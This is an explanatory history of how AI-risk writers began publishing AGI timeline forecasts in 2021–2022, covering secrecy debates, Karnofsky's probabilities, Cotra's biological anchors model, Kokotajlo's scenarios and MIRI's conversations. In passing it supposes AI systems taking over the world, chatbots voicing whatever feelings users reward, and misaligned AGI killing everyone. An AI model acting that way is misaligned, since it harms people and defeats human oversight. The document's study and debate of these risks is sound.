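# How the AI-risk community began to speak openly about near-term AGI, 2021–2022

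## Why did people worried about AI risk avoid discussing AGI dates before 2021?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do roughly all the intellectual work humans can. Since the 2000s, a loose community of researchers, funders and forum writers has worked on the risk that AGI could cause a catastrophe, possibly human extinction. Before 2021, many of them avoided saying in public how soon they expected AGI or giving their reasons for expecting it then. In 2021 and 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, some began to share their expectations and reasoning in forum posts and essays.

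Most of the discussion took place on two public websites. LessWrong, which Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009, is a forum about reasoning well where AI has always been a common topic. The EA Forum is for effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with money and careers. Yudkowsky had also co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on alignment, the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue what its makers intend. Other members of this AI-risk community worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), or inside the companies trying to build AGI, chiefly OpenAI and DeepMind. The community was small. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) put the annual budgets of MIRI and FHI at about $1 million each.

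The AI-risk community calls estimates of when AGI will arrive "AI timelines", and usually gives them as probabilities by year. Someone with short timelines thinks AGI is likely, or at least a serious possibility, within about 10 to 15 years. Holden Karnofsky, who then led Open Philanthropy, preferred to ask about transformative AI instead. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined this as AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher there, told Filan (2021), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, that she used the term for AI that makes economic growth ten times faster, so that the world economy doubles every two and a half years instead of every 25. An AI system could do that by speeding up science while remaining worse than people at many other things. A person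 can therefore consistently expect transformative AI before AGI, and a probability for one can't be used as a probability for the other.

### Forecasts, reasons and warnings

People who complain about the silence on timelines, or defend it, often conflate three kinds of statement: a forecast, which gives a date or a probability by some date; an explanation of the technical reasons for the forecast; and a warning to the general public that AGI may be near. Each can be made without the others, and each has its own dangers. An engineer can't learn how to build anything from "ten per cent by 2036", but might from the reasoning behind it. A warning to newspapers and legislators can do harm or good even if it has no technical content.

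The strongest argument for silence was that explaining why AGI might come soon could reveal a capability insight, a technical idea that would help someone build more powerful AI. Suppose a researcher expects AGI soon because two existing techniques would work unusually well together. The researcher cannot explain the forecast without naming the techniques, and any reader with a computing budget can then combine them. Nick Bostrom, FHI's director, had introduced a broader term, "information hazard", for true information whose spread could cause harm.

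Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, openly attacked this argument in July 2019 in a LessWrong essay titled "The AI Timelines Scam". Taylor described an AI organisation that expected AGI within 20 years but kept many of its reasons secret, saying they would help others build AGI sooner. A colleague had remarked that this made a really good lie, since nobody could disprove it. Despite the title, Taylor suspected motivated reasoning more than conscious lying, in a field where predicting that AGI is near brings in money. She also reported that a well-regarded person in AI risk had discouraged her from writing publicly about the technical arguments, because getting people to think them through might speed up AGI.

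A MIRI employee, replying in a personal capacity, explained the reticence by analogy to nuclear weapons. Physicists had private information about whether such weapons were possible, including intuitions from their own experiments. Discussing it openly would have had drawbacks, and secrecy was sensible. Anyone who thinks AGI is near because technology X fits neatly with technology Y is in a similar position. The employee acknowledged a drawback to secrecy too: perhaps other people have already tried to combine X and Y and failed, and a private circle is less likely to hear of it. But a group's strategy can reveal facts even when the group keeps them secret. The employee's example was the Space Shuttle, which the American government justified by savings that did not add up. The Soviets inferred that it had a secret purpose and built a copy. If there had been a secret purpose, they might well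 have discovered it that way.

Another commenter pointed out that the analogy justifies less secrecy than its users wanted. A researcher could publish a full probability distribution, say how much of it rests on technical views that must stay private, and publish everything else, such as base rates and historical comparisons. Total silence makes safety researchers more likely to be wrong, because nobody outside their circle checks the reasoning, and it forces each newcomer to reconstruct the arguments. Most theories about how AGI will arrive are also probably mistaken, so publishing them would reveal little. The MIRI employee mostly agreed. Taylor also proposed testing claims of danger by having the holder of a secret show it to a third person whom both sides trust, who would then report only how dangerous it is. After this exchange, there was still a case for withholding some technical reasons,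 but the case for withholding a bare forecast on the same ground looked weak.

The race argument for silence does apply to bare forecasts. According to this argument, saying AGI is near draws people and money into building it sooner, and hurried builders take fewer precautions. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, also from 2016, Karnofsky worried that institutions racing to deploy powerful systems might not take enough care. Taylor's essay, though written against secrecy, contains good evidence for this view. In 1982 the Japanese government launched the Fifth Generation project, which aimed to achieve artificial intelligence through massively parallel computing. Americans feared that Japan would leapfrog them, so a group of companies formed a research consortium and the Defense Department began a large programme of its own. The Japanese project fell far short of its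 goals, but fear of it had led Americans to fund their own projects.

In the 2010s, the argument that AGI forecasts would attract investment came without an estimate of how much a few more forecasts would add. Investors were already putting money into AI. Karnofsky noted in 2016 that Google had bought DeepMind for $500 million and that OpenAI's funders had committed $1 billion. Investors also didn't need LessWrong for encouragement, because DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg had been giving even odds of AGI by 2028 since at least 2011.

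Credibility was a more ordinary worry. A failed forecast would embarrass its author and could damage a young field that wanted established scientists to take it seriously. Cotra told Filan about forecasts that Ray Kurzweil, Marvin Minsky and others had made from the 1990s onwards by comparing the computing power of the brain with the falling price of chips. These forecasts tended to put AGI somewhere between 2010 and 2030, and many people did not take them seriously. Even careful forecasters can lose credibility. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years, then nine times out of ten it won't arrive by then, and outsiders will remember a false alarm.

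The objection to warning the general public went beyond embarrassment. Karnofsky thought that efforts to draw attention to AI risk could feed crude or inaccurate media coverage, which could lead to premature or counterproductive regulation. He believed that such efforts had already contributed to this kind of coverage to some degree. His objection would apply even if no one had any secrets and every forecast were sound.

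People at AI companies kept quiet for the simpler reason that their employers required it. In a long LessWrong comment of December 2019, the commenter wrote that DeepMind had visitors to its offices sign non-disclosure agreements and made employees get permission for blog posts about AI. The commenter guessed that such rules accounted for a substantial part of the silence, but was not sure. The comment is also the most direct testimony there is about the restraint as a whole. It was almost certainly written by Ben Pace, of the team that runs LessWrong, because another participant credits "Ben" with posting one of the links that the commenter claims to have posted.

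### The hush

On 19 December 2019, Anna Salamon opened a question-and-answer session on LessWrong titled *We run the Center for Applied Rationality, AMA*. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) is a nonprofit that runs workshops on reasoning and also recruits people into alignment research. A user, Riceissa, had heard from at least two sources that the leaders of MIRI and CFAR, Salamon in particular, had very short timelines and a high p(doom) (the probability a person assigns to AI causing human extinction or a comparable catastrophe), and asked whether this was true.

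In his reply to Riceissa, Pace remembered the community becoming quieter about timelines around the time of the second AI conference held by the Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, in January 2017. Since then he had noticed mixed signals and a good deal of fear, rarely with an explanation. "Many clued-in people will explicitly recommend not sharing information about timelines," he wrote, and he named Open Philanthropy, OpenAI, MIRI and FHI as the places he had in mind. He had never discussed the subject with people at CFAR.

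Pace worried about how silence on timelines affected everyone else's beliefs. He compared the community to a herd fleeing a jaguar that most of the animals haven't seen. They run because the others are running, which is often rational. Economists call this an information cascade. Each person treats the behaviour of earlier people as evidence, adds none of their own, and then becomes evidence for the next, so a hundred frightened people may be relying on the judgement of two or three. Normally people can ask those who reacted first what they saw. Pace complained that here the leaders would not say, even though many people based their other decisions on timelines. He granted that some secrets are worth keeping, but he did not believe that the people keeping this one had thought nearly as hard about the costs as about the benefits.

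The thread included an example, a rumour that Dario Amodei, an AI researcher who later co-founded Anthropic, had talked at length about short timelines at the 2017 conference and that MIRI's leaders had become alarmed because of him. One participant had half believed this for about two years because they had seen little evidence against it. Another dismissed the idea that MIRI deferred to Amodei on timelines as "not even remotely reasonable". The rumour would have been much easier to check if either Amodei or MIRI had published their arguments.

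Pace's comment gives only one well-placed person's experience. It names organisations but nobody in them, and it describes advice rather than a policy. Taylor's story of the well-reputed person who discouraged her supports it, as does a short follow-up from Riceissa. Other participants had answered Riceissa's original question with a string of public statements by MIRI staff about timelines. Riceissa had already read them all, and had asked because they did not sound like what people were saying in private.

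MIRI's written secrecy policy covered research results, though readers sometimes take it for a policy about AGI dates. In November 2018 MIRI's executive director, Nate Soares, announced in *2018 Update* that most of its research would become "nondisclosed-by-default", meaning that results would stay inside the organisation unless someone explicitly decided to release them. Among his reasons were that half-confused early ideas are of little use to outsiders and that writing them up takes time. He also argued that researchers who might have to publish an idea flinch from having it until they have checked that it could not help anyone build more powerful AI, and that they seldom do the checking. Researchers reported thinking more freely in closed rooms, where everyone knew that nothing would be shared.

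Soares explained the danger with two comparisons. Interval arithmetic calculates with guaranteed bounds on the error, and its discovery does nothing to make ordinary computation faster. If a theory of alignment were like that, MIRI should spread it as widely as possible. Probability theory, however, was central to the discovery of modern machine learning, though its early developers could not have foreseen programs that classify photographs. An alignment theory of that kind might do harm in the wrong hands, and Soares saw no way to tell in advance which kind MIRI would get.

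None of this covers forecasts, and MIRI disclosed a vague one in the same document, reporting that many of its people considered short timelines "at least plausible", amid significant disagreement. Soares wanted secrecy because timelines might be long. He reasoned that if deep learning was already on the brink of AGI, MIRI's ideas would have no time to influence anyone's capabilities research, so secrecy would matter less.

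The last piece of evidence for restraint is even milder. On 18 September 2020, *Draft report on AI timelines* (Cotra, 2020) gave LessWrong readers a link to a study of when transformative AI might arrive. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* puts the study at over 200 pages with the appendices. Cotra wrote, "I'd prefer if people didn't share it widely in a low-bandwidth way", such as by posting key graphics on Facebook or Twitter. She explained that the conclusions did not yet reflect Open Philanthropy's institutional view and that the report might contain errors. Neither reason is an information hazard. She had made the full text and a working model public, and she asked only that people not circulate the charts without the argument. When the alignment researcher Rohin Shah posted a summary under *Draft report on AI timelines*, he respected her request by removing the graphs, but he kept the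 median date.

Cotra's method, which she called biological anchors, estimates when someone could afford to train a transformative model. She starts from an estimate by her colleague Joe Carlsmith that the human brain does the equivalent of about 10^15 arithmetic operations per second, and guesses that a transformative model built with the methods of 2020 would need about ten times as many to run. The computation needed to train it is very uncertain, so she uses six reference points, or anchors. The lowest starts from what one brain computes in its first 32 years, about 10^24 operations. The highest is what all animal brains computed over the whole of evolution, about 10^41. Three anchors extrapolate from how training computation rises with the size of existing models, and differ in how long the model must work at a task, from seconds to years, before it gets feedback. The sixth limits the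 model's parameter count to the amount of information in the human genome. Cotra gives the three extrapolations 65% of the weight, the lifetime anchor 5%, and the genome and evolution anchors 10% each, and keeps 10% for the chance that none of them is enough. She then estimates how much computation a buyer could afford. She assumes that better algorithms halve the computation needed every two to three years, that the computation a dollar buys doubles every two and a half years, and that spending on the largest training run reaches $1 billion in 2025 and then doubles about every two years. The chance that someone can train a transformative model by a given year is the chance that the required computation is affordable by then. The median came out at 2052, which she rounded to 2050 for transformative AI itself, a date she would bring forward in 2022. She regarded 2040 and 2080 as the earliest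 and latest plausible medians.

Cotra told Filan that she did not think much had been publicly available on the question before her report. She saw people's views as clustered at two extremes. Some expected AGI any day because a computer as powerful as a brain had become cheap, and others thought it was about 70 years away because deep learning could not lead all the way to AGI. Hardly anyone had published an argument about the dates in between.

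### What they had said in public

Forecasts, however, were public. On 6 May 2016 Karnofsky, the head of Open Philanthropy, a large funder, wrote in an official blog post that he saw at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years. He was fairly confident that a thorough investigation would support this estimate, and highly confident that it would support one of at least 1%. He used the forecast to justify making AI risk a priority. Open Philanthropy later restated it as at least 10% by 2036.

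Karnofsky told readers that he could not "feasibly" share all the information behind his view, which drew on a large number of undocumented conversations. He said he had looked at surveys of AI researchers but thought little of them, because respondents seemed to answer off the cuff. He gave more weight to long technical discussions with three friends, Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, about recent progress and the remaining obstacles. The word "feasibly" suggests that writing everything down would have been a lot of work, with no hint that it would have been dangerous. Either way, outsiders were left with a number and a list of people to trust.

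Participants who answered Riceissa found several more statements. In March 2016 Yudkowsky declined to name a year because nobody had good knowledge of it, but conceded that if someone held a gun to his head he would infer a planning horizon of 8 to 40 years from his own behaviour. He said part of the lower limit came from how little he thought he could do in under eight years, so it reflects his options as well as his beliefs. In 2017 MIRI announced that its senior staff now considered shorter timelines more likely than before. As a group, the staff still gave medium-to-high probability to there being no AGI by 2035, though the research staff's average probability of AGI before that year had risen moderately. MIRI gave no figures for any of these estimates.

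*There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2017) argued against predicting a date for AGI at all. It begins with a 1968 psychology experiment in which students filled out questionnaires while smoke came into the room. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who feigned indifference responded only 10% of the time. Yudkowsky interprets this as people holding back for fear of looking foolish. He says a fire alarm removes that fear because everyone knows that everyone else knows, so they can leave without losing face. He predicted that nothing short of a running AGI would ever do the same for AGI, and that people who planned to start worrying when the signs became clear would therefore never start.

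Yudkowsky supported this with cases in which the experts closest to a technology misjudged how far off it was. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that powered flight was 50 years away, two years before he helped to build the first aeroplane. Enrico Fermi was 90% confident in 1939 that a fission chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he oversaw one. Yudkowsky argued that when people can't see how to do something, it feels the same to them whether it is 50 years away or two. He also described a conference panel of prominent AI figures, most of whom had been agreeing that AGI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive feat they were confident nobody could achieve in the next two years, and after a silence, two of them answered.

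Yudkowsky's essay complicates the charge of secrecy, because someone who believes that nobody can forecast AGI isn't hiding anything by not giving a date. It also bears on the confidentiality problem, because in his account only people who know the leading project from the inside have any chance of predicting when AGI will arrive, and those people had the employers with the strictest confidentiality rules. Yudkowsky didn't favor full disclosure either, and remarked in passing that the project that reaches AGI might publish its theories before proving them, "although I hope not".

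The forecasts were vague and few, but the best-known organisations had published some. The general public had also been warned, at least about the danger. Yudkowsky recalled Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and Elon Musk's tweets about it as a rock through the Overton window, the range of publicly acceptable opinion. But there was no public campaign to say that AGI might be near, and people openly gave their reasons for avoiding one. Karnofsky feared bad press coverage and bad regulation, while MIRI thought that enough other people were already doing outreach.

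People mainly withheld their reasons for expecting AGI by a particular date. Pace complained about missing explanations, and the advice Taylor received concerned technical arguments. Cotra's report provided some of the missing reasoning in September 2020, but it explained a date of about 2050, not why people at MIRI or OpenAI might expect AGI in 10 or 15 years.

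## Who began publishing AGI forecasts in 2021, and what did they say?

In 2021 a few writers told the public much more about what they expected from AI. Karnofsky gave probabilities for transformative AI by three different dates and explained where they came from. Daniel Kokotajlo, a philosopher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies the worst outcomes of advanced AI, argued that Cotra's median date was too late, then published a year-by-year story about AI through 2026. MIRI published conversations in which Yudkowsky described in detail how he thought things would go but would not say when.

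### Karnofsky's probabilities

On 30 June 2021 Karnofsky posted an outline of his "Most Important Century" series on his blog, Cold Takes. The last of the series' eleven posts appeared on the EA Forum on 14 September.

In 2016 Karnofsky had told readers that he couldn't feasibly share everything behind his forecast. Five years later he told 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on careers that do good, that this had come to feel unhealthy. Open Philanthropy was making very large decisions based on "informal conversations, whiteboard-y stuff, Google Docs floating around", and sceptics had nothing to read and criticise. He and his colleagues had tried explaining the view to AI researchers and economists in person, but they couldn't state it precisely enough for anyone to refute. So Open Philanthropy's staff wrote technical reports on the main questions. The reports were public, but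 most were dense, and readers could not easily see how they fitted together. Karnofsky wrote the series for interested non-specialists, to put the whole argument in one place.

The argument starts with economic growth rather than AI. The world economy has grown by a few per cent a year for about two centuries. In *The "most important century" blog post series*, his summary of the posts, Karnofsky points out that this can't last, although most people think of it as normal. Growth of 2% a year for 8,200 years would multiply the economy by about 10^70, roughly the number of atoms in the galaxy, so every atom would have to support an economy the size of today's. Growth must therefore slow, collapse, or speed up and reach its limits sooner. In any of these cases, people alive now are living in a very unusual period.

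He then asks what could speed up growth. For most of history, more food meant more people, more people had more ideas, and better ideas produced more food. This loop broke about two hundred years ago, when extra wealth began to make people richer instead of more numerous. Software that could do research would restore the loop, because its owners could spend the proceeds on running more copies. Suppose doubling the economy doubles the number of researchers, and this doubles the growth rate. Each doubling then takes half as long as the one before, and since 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... never exceeds 2, infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time. This is why standard growth models produce infinite output by a finite date once innovation is fully automated. A real economy would run into physical limits first, but Karnofsky thinks 100,000 years of change could happen in ten years, or even one.

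He calls such software PASTA, for "process for automating scientific and technological advancement", and uses it as his main example of transformative AI.

In *AI Timelines*, Karnofsky compared several kinds of evidence to estimate when PASTA might arrive, including a survey of AI researchers and Cotra's biological anchors model. He also used a report that deliberately left out nearly everything about AI except how long people had been trying to build AGI, how much effort they had put in, and that they hadn't yet succeeded.

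| Basis of the estimate | By 2036 | By 2060 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of AI researchers | about 20% | about 50% | about 70% |
| Cotra's biological anchors | over 10% | about 50% (by 2055) | about 80% |
| Past effort alone | 8% | 13% | 20% |
| Karnofsky's overall view | over 10% | about 50% | about two-thirds |

These sources don't all forecast the same thing. The researchers were asked about human-level machine intelligence, and the minority who got a differently worded question gave much later dates. Karnofsky treats all the figures as applying to something at least as capable as PASTA, so if anything they should underestimate the chance of PASTA itself.

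Karnofsky's three figures imply that the yearly chance of transformative AI arriving, if it hasn't already, rises and then falls. Assuming a constant yearly chance within each period, it is about 0.7% from 2021 to 2036, as the probability that transformative AI still hasn't arrived drops from 100% to 90%. It rises to about 2.4% from 2036 to 2060, as that probability drops to 50%, and falls to about 1% from 2060 to 2100, as it drops to 33%. The first rate is a minimum because Karnofsky said "more than" 10% by 2036. The peak between 2036 and 2060 fits Cotra's model, in which someone can probably afford to train a transformative system at some point in those decades. The later decline makes sense if a failure by 2060 would suggest that computing power had not been the main obstacle.

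In the roadmap to the series, Karnofsky called biological anchors the main factor in his forecasts, so the agreement between his figures and Cotra's is weak evidence that either is right. He disclosed that he was co-CEO of the organisation that had produced many of the reports. Outside experts had reviewed most of the important ones, and some disagreed significantly, though Karnofsky didn't think they had found the reports to contradict a clear consensus. He said that much of his thinking came from the AI researchers Carl Shulman, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano. Amodei was also one of the three friends he had relied on in 2016, but unlike in 2016, readers could now check the arguments for themselves.

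One post addresses the reaction that all this is too wild to believe. If humanity's future is about as long as its past, there will be between 1,000 and 100,000 centuries in total, so a randomly chosen one has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the most important. Karnofsky put the chance for this century at 15–30%. He gave transformative AI a two-thirds chance of arriving by 2100. If it did, he thought there was at least a 50% chance that humans would soon stop being the main force in world events. If that happened, he thought there was at least a 50% chance that whatever replaced them could build a civilisation that would fill the galaxy and last for billions of years. Multiplied together, these give a chance of at least one in six.

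He answered that this century is not a random one. If civilisation is going to spread through the galaxy at some point in the next 100,000 years, people alive today are near the beginning of its history, when the spread would start. This reasoning still gives a probability of only about one in 1,000, or about a hundredth of what he needed. He made up some of the difference with economic history, since the world economy had grown more in the last two centuries than in all earlier ones put together. He also pointed out that AI research began only in 1956, so the next few decades could contain a large share of all the effort ever put into it.

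Karnofsky's median of 2060 was 39 years away, so he did not have short timelines. He wrote that the steady growth of the world economy made him especially sceptical of forecasts of transformative AI by 2036 or earlier. His figure for 2036 had barely changed since 2016, when he gave transformative AI at least a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years.

The series made the subject more respectable. Karnofsky had started by looking for the best charities fighting malaria and other diseases in poor countries, and he now helped run a foundation that had recommended more than $1 billion in grants. A LessWrong moderator who reposted the series there called it possibly "the most compelling extant write-up" of the case that we live in an exceptionally important time. In April 2022, an EA Forum user who strongly doubted that AGI had even a 10% chance of arriving within ten years cited Karnofsky's estimates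 as the most reasonable consensus. These reactions show that people in the community could now cite a forecast by someone who wasn't known for extreme views, but they don't show that outsiders had been persuaded. Some EA Forum readers also disliked the framing. One wanted people to focus on the claim that AI will be "really, really big", since comparing this century with all later ones made the argument easier to dismiss as speculation.

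### Why Karnofsky asked for vigilance

Karnofsky argued that the stakes were enormous but did not tell readers what to do about them. He explained why in *How to make the best of the most important century?*, which describes two ways of thinking about the problem. Someone with a "caution" frame worries that people will build powerful AI too hastily, and wants governments and companies to slow down and cooperate. Someone with a "competition" frame worries about who will build it first, and may want to help a favoured country or company move faster. Each will often see the other's efforts as harmful.

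Which frame is better depends largely on how hard alignment is, and the people who had studied that question the most held very different views. Karnofsky cited an informal survey sent to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk. Respondents' estimates of the chance that alignment problems would drastically reduce the value of the future ranged from below 5% to above 95%, with answers almost everywhere in between.

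Karnofsky expected most people to drift towards competition for bad reasons, because helping the good side win is more exciting than avoiding an accident that would hurt everyone, and speeding up a company's research is more lucrative than slowing it down. His concern is a version of the race argument for silence, because a reader who accepts that AI will be powerful but not that it may be misaligned has a reason to build it quickly. He published his forecast anyway, but tried to convey both ideas together. He thought the world was very short of people who expected rapid change from AI, took misalignment seriously and wanted a good outcome for everyone, and he listed spreading this outlook among the few clearly helpful actions. He also hoped that if the argument became better known, someone would find the flaw in it.

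The series ends with *Call to Vigilance* rather than a call to action. Karnofsky asked readers to do whatever was robustly good, such as alignment research, and otherwise to put themselves in a position to help later. He suggested learning about AI and national security, moving towards relevant careers, getting to know people with the same concerns, and filling in a form so that he could find them if he needed their skills. Money wasn't the main constraint, and he doubted that even $1 trillion sent to the right place would let everyone relax. He described his own mood as a mixture of "intensity, urgency, confusion and hesitance".

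### Kokotajlo's trillionfold increase in computing power

Kokotajlo's first contribution, *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* (2021), appeared in March, a few months before Karnofsky's series. An OOM is an order of magnitude, or a factor of ten, so 12 of them make a trillion. Kokotajlo tried to find the assumption on which people with short and long timelines most disagreed. After months of changing the settings in the spreadsheet version of Cotra's model, he had concluded that it was how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI with the ideas of 2020.

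Cotra's median was about 10^35 operations. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for playing the video game StarCraft, had each taken about 10^23, a trillionth as many. So Kokotajlo asked readers to imagine that in 2016 a "Compute Fairy" had made every computer a trillion times faster, with memory and bandwidth to match, and to estimate the probability that someone would have built transformative AI by the end of 2020. A person who accepts Cotra's distribution should answer 50%.

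To make the question less abstract, he described five projects that people could attempt with 10^35 operations:

- OmegaStar is AlphaStar enlarged to the size of a human brain, trained on all 30,000 or so games sold on the online shop Steam, and then on text and video from the internet.
- Amp(GPT-7) starts with a language model almost a million times larger than GPT-3. People write small programs that call the model to split up a task, do the parts and combine the results, and then assemble these into large "bureaucracies" that can pursue goals. The researchers run 50,000 such bureaucracies, keep the best, and repeat.
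- Crystal Nights repeats evolution in a simulated world. Cotra had estimated that this would take 10^41 operations, so its designers would have to be a million times more efficient than nature, for example by starting with large-brained animals and breeding them for intelligence.
- Skunkworks uses detailed simulations to design rockets, antennas and perhaps nanomachines, testing thousands of variations on each design.
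- Neuromorph starts from a rough scan of a human brain and fills in the missing details at random. Simulating one such brain for a year would take about 10^25 operations, so the budget would pay for ten billion attempts.

Kokotajlo thought there was a 90% chance that at least one project of this kind would produce something transformative. His estimate was 99% before he adjusted for other people's opinions and things he hadn't thought of. He couldn't think of a plausible way for all five to fail, and asked anyone who could to tell him.

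Cotra put 50% of the probability below 10^35 operations. Raising that to 80% moves the median for transformative AI about ten years earlier, from 2050 to around 2040. She assumed that after 2025, better algorithms, cheaper chips and increased spending would together multiply the effective computation available to the largest buyer by about two and a half each year, or by ten every two and a half years, so ten years add about four orders of magnitude. Kokotajlo's own 90% would imply an even earlier median, but he worked out a date only for the 80% case and did not state his own median.

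A reviewer on LessWrong praised the question but thought the examples "too fun for their own good". Running a bureaucracy for 100 million steps sounds impressive, but the large numbers weren't connected to any particular ability, and nobody knew what 100 million steps would achieve that a hundred thousand would not. Kokotajlo replied that he had never meant to impress anyone with the size of a trillion, which meant nothing to him either. His evidence was the way existing systems improved as they grew, and he had left readers to extrapolate from that themselves. The reviewer's criticism is still fair, because although the post identifies the disagreement precisely, someone who isn't already convinced that scaling up leads to general abilities will find little in it to change their mind.

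Kokotajlo gave technical reasons for expecting transformative AI sooner, the kind of statement members of the community had been most reluctant to make. He relied only on published systems and trends and Cotra's public model. Amp(GPT-7) comes fairly close to a capability insight, because he explained how to turn a language model into an agent that makes plans and writes notes to itself. But other people were already building libraries of programs around GPT-3, and he was describing where that work might lead.

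### A history of the next five years

On 6 August 2021 Kokotajlo posted a second piece, *What 2026 looks like*. He had written it for a workshop on vignettes, short stories about how AI might develop. He described 2022 as realistically as he could, then took that account as given and described 2023, and continued year by year. Most people who write stories about the future instead choose an ending and arrange events to reach it.

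Writing a forecast year by year forces an author to be specific. Someone who predicts "transformative AI by 2040" doesn't have to decide what chatbots will be like in 2024 or who will pay for them. Kokotajlo did, and wrote that it became "painfully obvious how little I know about the future". Because the uncertainty compounds each year, the story as a whole was almost certain to be wrong, even if each year was the most plausible continuation of the last. He expected events to diverge from it quickly, and said that anyone who wanted to hold this against him should produce an equally detailed story of their own from 2021 that had done better.

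*What 2026 looks like* predicted that by 2022 companies would have replaced GPT-3 with models that also handle images, and people would pay to talk to fun but erratic chatbots. In 2023 the largest models would cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, and investors would put large sums into start-ups, but most of the products wouldn't work yet. The excitement would fade in 2024, while America and China fought over chips with export controls and tariffs. By 2025 researchers would care less about making models bigger than about letting them run longer before answering, and AI would play the negotiation game Diplomacy as well as human experts. In 2026 AI assistants would finally become useful for serious work, and hundreds of millions of people would talk to chatbots regularly, but the world economy would not be growing noticeably faster.

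Much of the story concerns politics. Governments, parties and companies train models to persuade people, and by 2026 the internet has split into territories, each with its own censorship and propaganda. Chatbots learn to talk about their feelings in whatever way users reward, and Kokotajlo leaves open whether they have any. They hold consistent opinions because inconsistency embarrasses the companies that make them. In *Introducing AI 2027* (2025), the blogger Scott Alexander joked that Kokotajlo "got it all right", then listed exceptions, including the predictions about propaganda.

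The story contains no date for AGI. Kokotajlo wrote at the time that he was posting the first five years to get feedback and intended to continue until he reached "singularity/extinction/utopia/etc." He never published the next instalment. In a comment after ChatGPT came out, he said that his median for AGI in August 2021 had been about 2029. In his unfinished draft of the 2027 instalment, AI took over the world. He had found the takeover difficult and confusing to write about, and had wanted to get the rest online first. In April 2025, when he introduced a new scenario called *AI 2027*, he said more bluntly that he had "chickened out".

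These explanations are compatible, and none of them involves an information hazard. But by stopping when he did, Kokotajlo made the story seem much less alarming than his beliefs. He later worried that people who expected AGI in 20 years or more had read it, found it about right, and failed to notice that the systems he described for 2026 were close to being able to take over AI research. The entry for 2023 contained one clue, which was that almost half of the AI-risk community expects some point of no return by 2030. The most detailed forecast of 2021 therefore left out its author's most important prediction, and readers could learn more about his timelines from the less vivid argument about computing power.

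### MIRI's outlook

In early September 2021, Yudkowsky answered questions in a private online chat room that hid the other participants' identities, even from him, so that they could speak candidly. MIRI published an edited transcript in November. The participants had hardly discussed timelines, so the transcript included a preface quoting Soares, MIRI's executive director, who put the chance of AGI by 2070 at around 85%. Soares had written this in response to a report by Carlsmith, Cotra's colleague, on the risks of power-seeking AI.

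Karnofsky's figures imply a chance of about 55% for transformative AI by 2070, if one applies the rate of 1% a year after 2060. Soares was much more confident, at 85%, and his estimate was for AGI, which is probably harder to build. But his estimate is compatible with very different views of the near future. If the yearly chance were constant, it would be about 3.8% and the median would fall around 2039, but a person could also believe in 85% by 2070 while thinking AGI very unlikely before 2045. MIRI's statements in 2017 and 2018 had been vague, whereas Soares gave a probability and a date, though the date was 49 years away.

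Soares gave more of his reasoning than MIRI usually had. He thought AI had probably come further since 1970 than it still had to go. Fifteen years earlier, people had said AGI was far off because computers couldn't recognise images, play Go or StarCraft, or help programmers, and computers could now do nearly all of that. The obstacles people could still name were intangible. He considered estimates like Cotra's conservative, because he did not expect a machine to need as much computation as a brain and thought new ideas might help a great deal over 50 years. He had also tried to adjust his expectations so that progress was faster than he expected about as often as it was slower, and had ended up expecting a lot of progress.

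Soares described his position as the "penultimate epistemic state" on AGI. In the final state, a person knows of a project that is on the brink of success. He knew of none, but wouldn't have been very shocked to hear of one. That news might come in two years, or in 10 or 20, and he would have no right to complain that something else should have happened first. He based this partly on the history of aeroplanes and nuclear energy, examples Yudkowsky had used in 2017. When a technology is very far away, experts can point to specific hurdles, and he thought AI had left that stage a few years before. He conceded that the world looks much the same when a technology is close as when it is a little further off. The argument is therefore good evidence against a date of 2150, but almost useless for choosing between 2025 and 2040.

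Yudkowsky spent the chat explaining why the situation looked "incredibly grim" to him, mainly for technical reasons. He expected that once one group could build AGI, others would manage it within months or a couple of years, and that aligning a system powerful enough to stop them would take longer than that. He imagined DeepMind building AGI first, another company following a year later, and then less careful companies, hobbyists and intelligence agencies. He thought that even if the first few groups held back, someone would eventually increase a system's power to a dangerous level.

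He also said that recent progress had changed his mind. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he had argued that AI could improve very quickly by rewriting itself. He now said that programs had become general with much simpler designs than he had expected, and that they improved quickly with more computing power. He thought AI might therefore gain abilities fast before it could improve itself, and might even spend a while around the human level. He expected AGI to resemble MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, more than GPT-3, because he thought MuZero, unlike GPT-3, got better with more computation.

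Yudkowsky's argument did not depend on a date. He said that if you compared the progress alignment researchers would make over the next *N* years with the AGI that would arrive after *N* years, the result was that everybody died. He never gave a value for *N*, though he said he didn't have "very long timelines" and suspected that a participant who was more hopeful about solving small problems must have longer ones. Some participants disagreed with his pessimism. Steve Omohundro, who gave up his anonymity, said he was much more optimistic because mathematical proofs could constrain what intelligent systems do.

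Over the following weeks MIRI published a series of longer conversations between Yudkowsky and researchers who disagreed with him, including Christiano and Richard Ngo. They argued more about takeoff speed, or how quickly AI would go from modestly useful to overwhelmingly powerful, than about when takeoff would begin. Christiano expected a smoother transition than Yudkowsky did. The two questions are easy to confuse, but a person can expect AGI to be 50 years away and still expect takeoff to last only a week.

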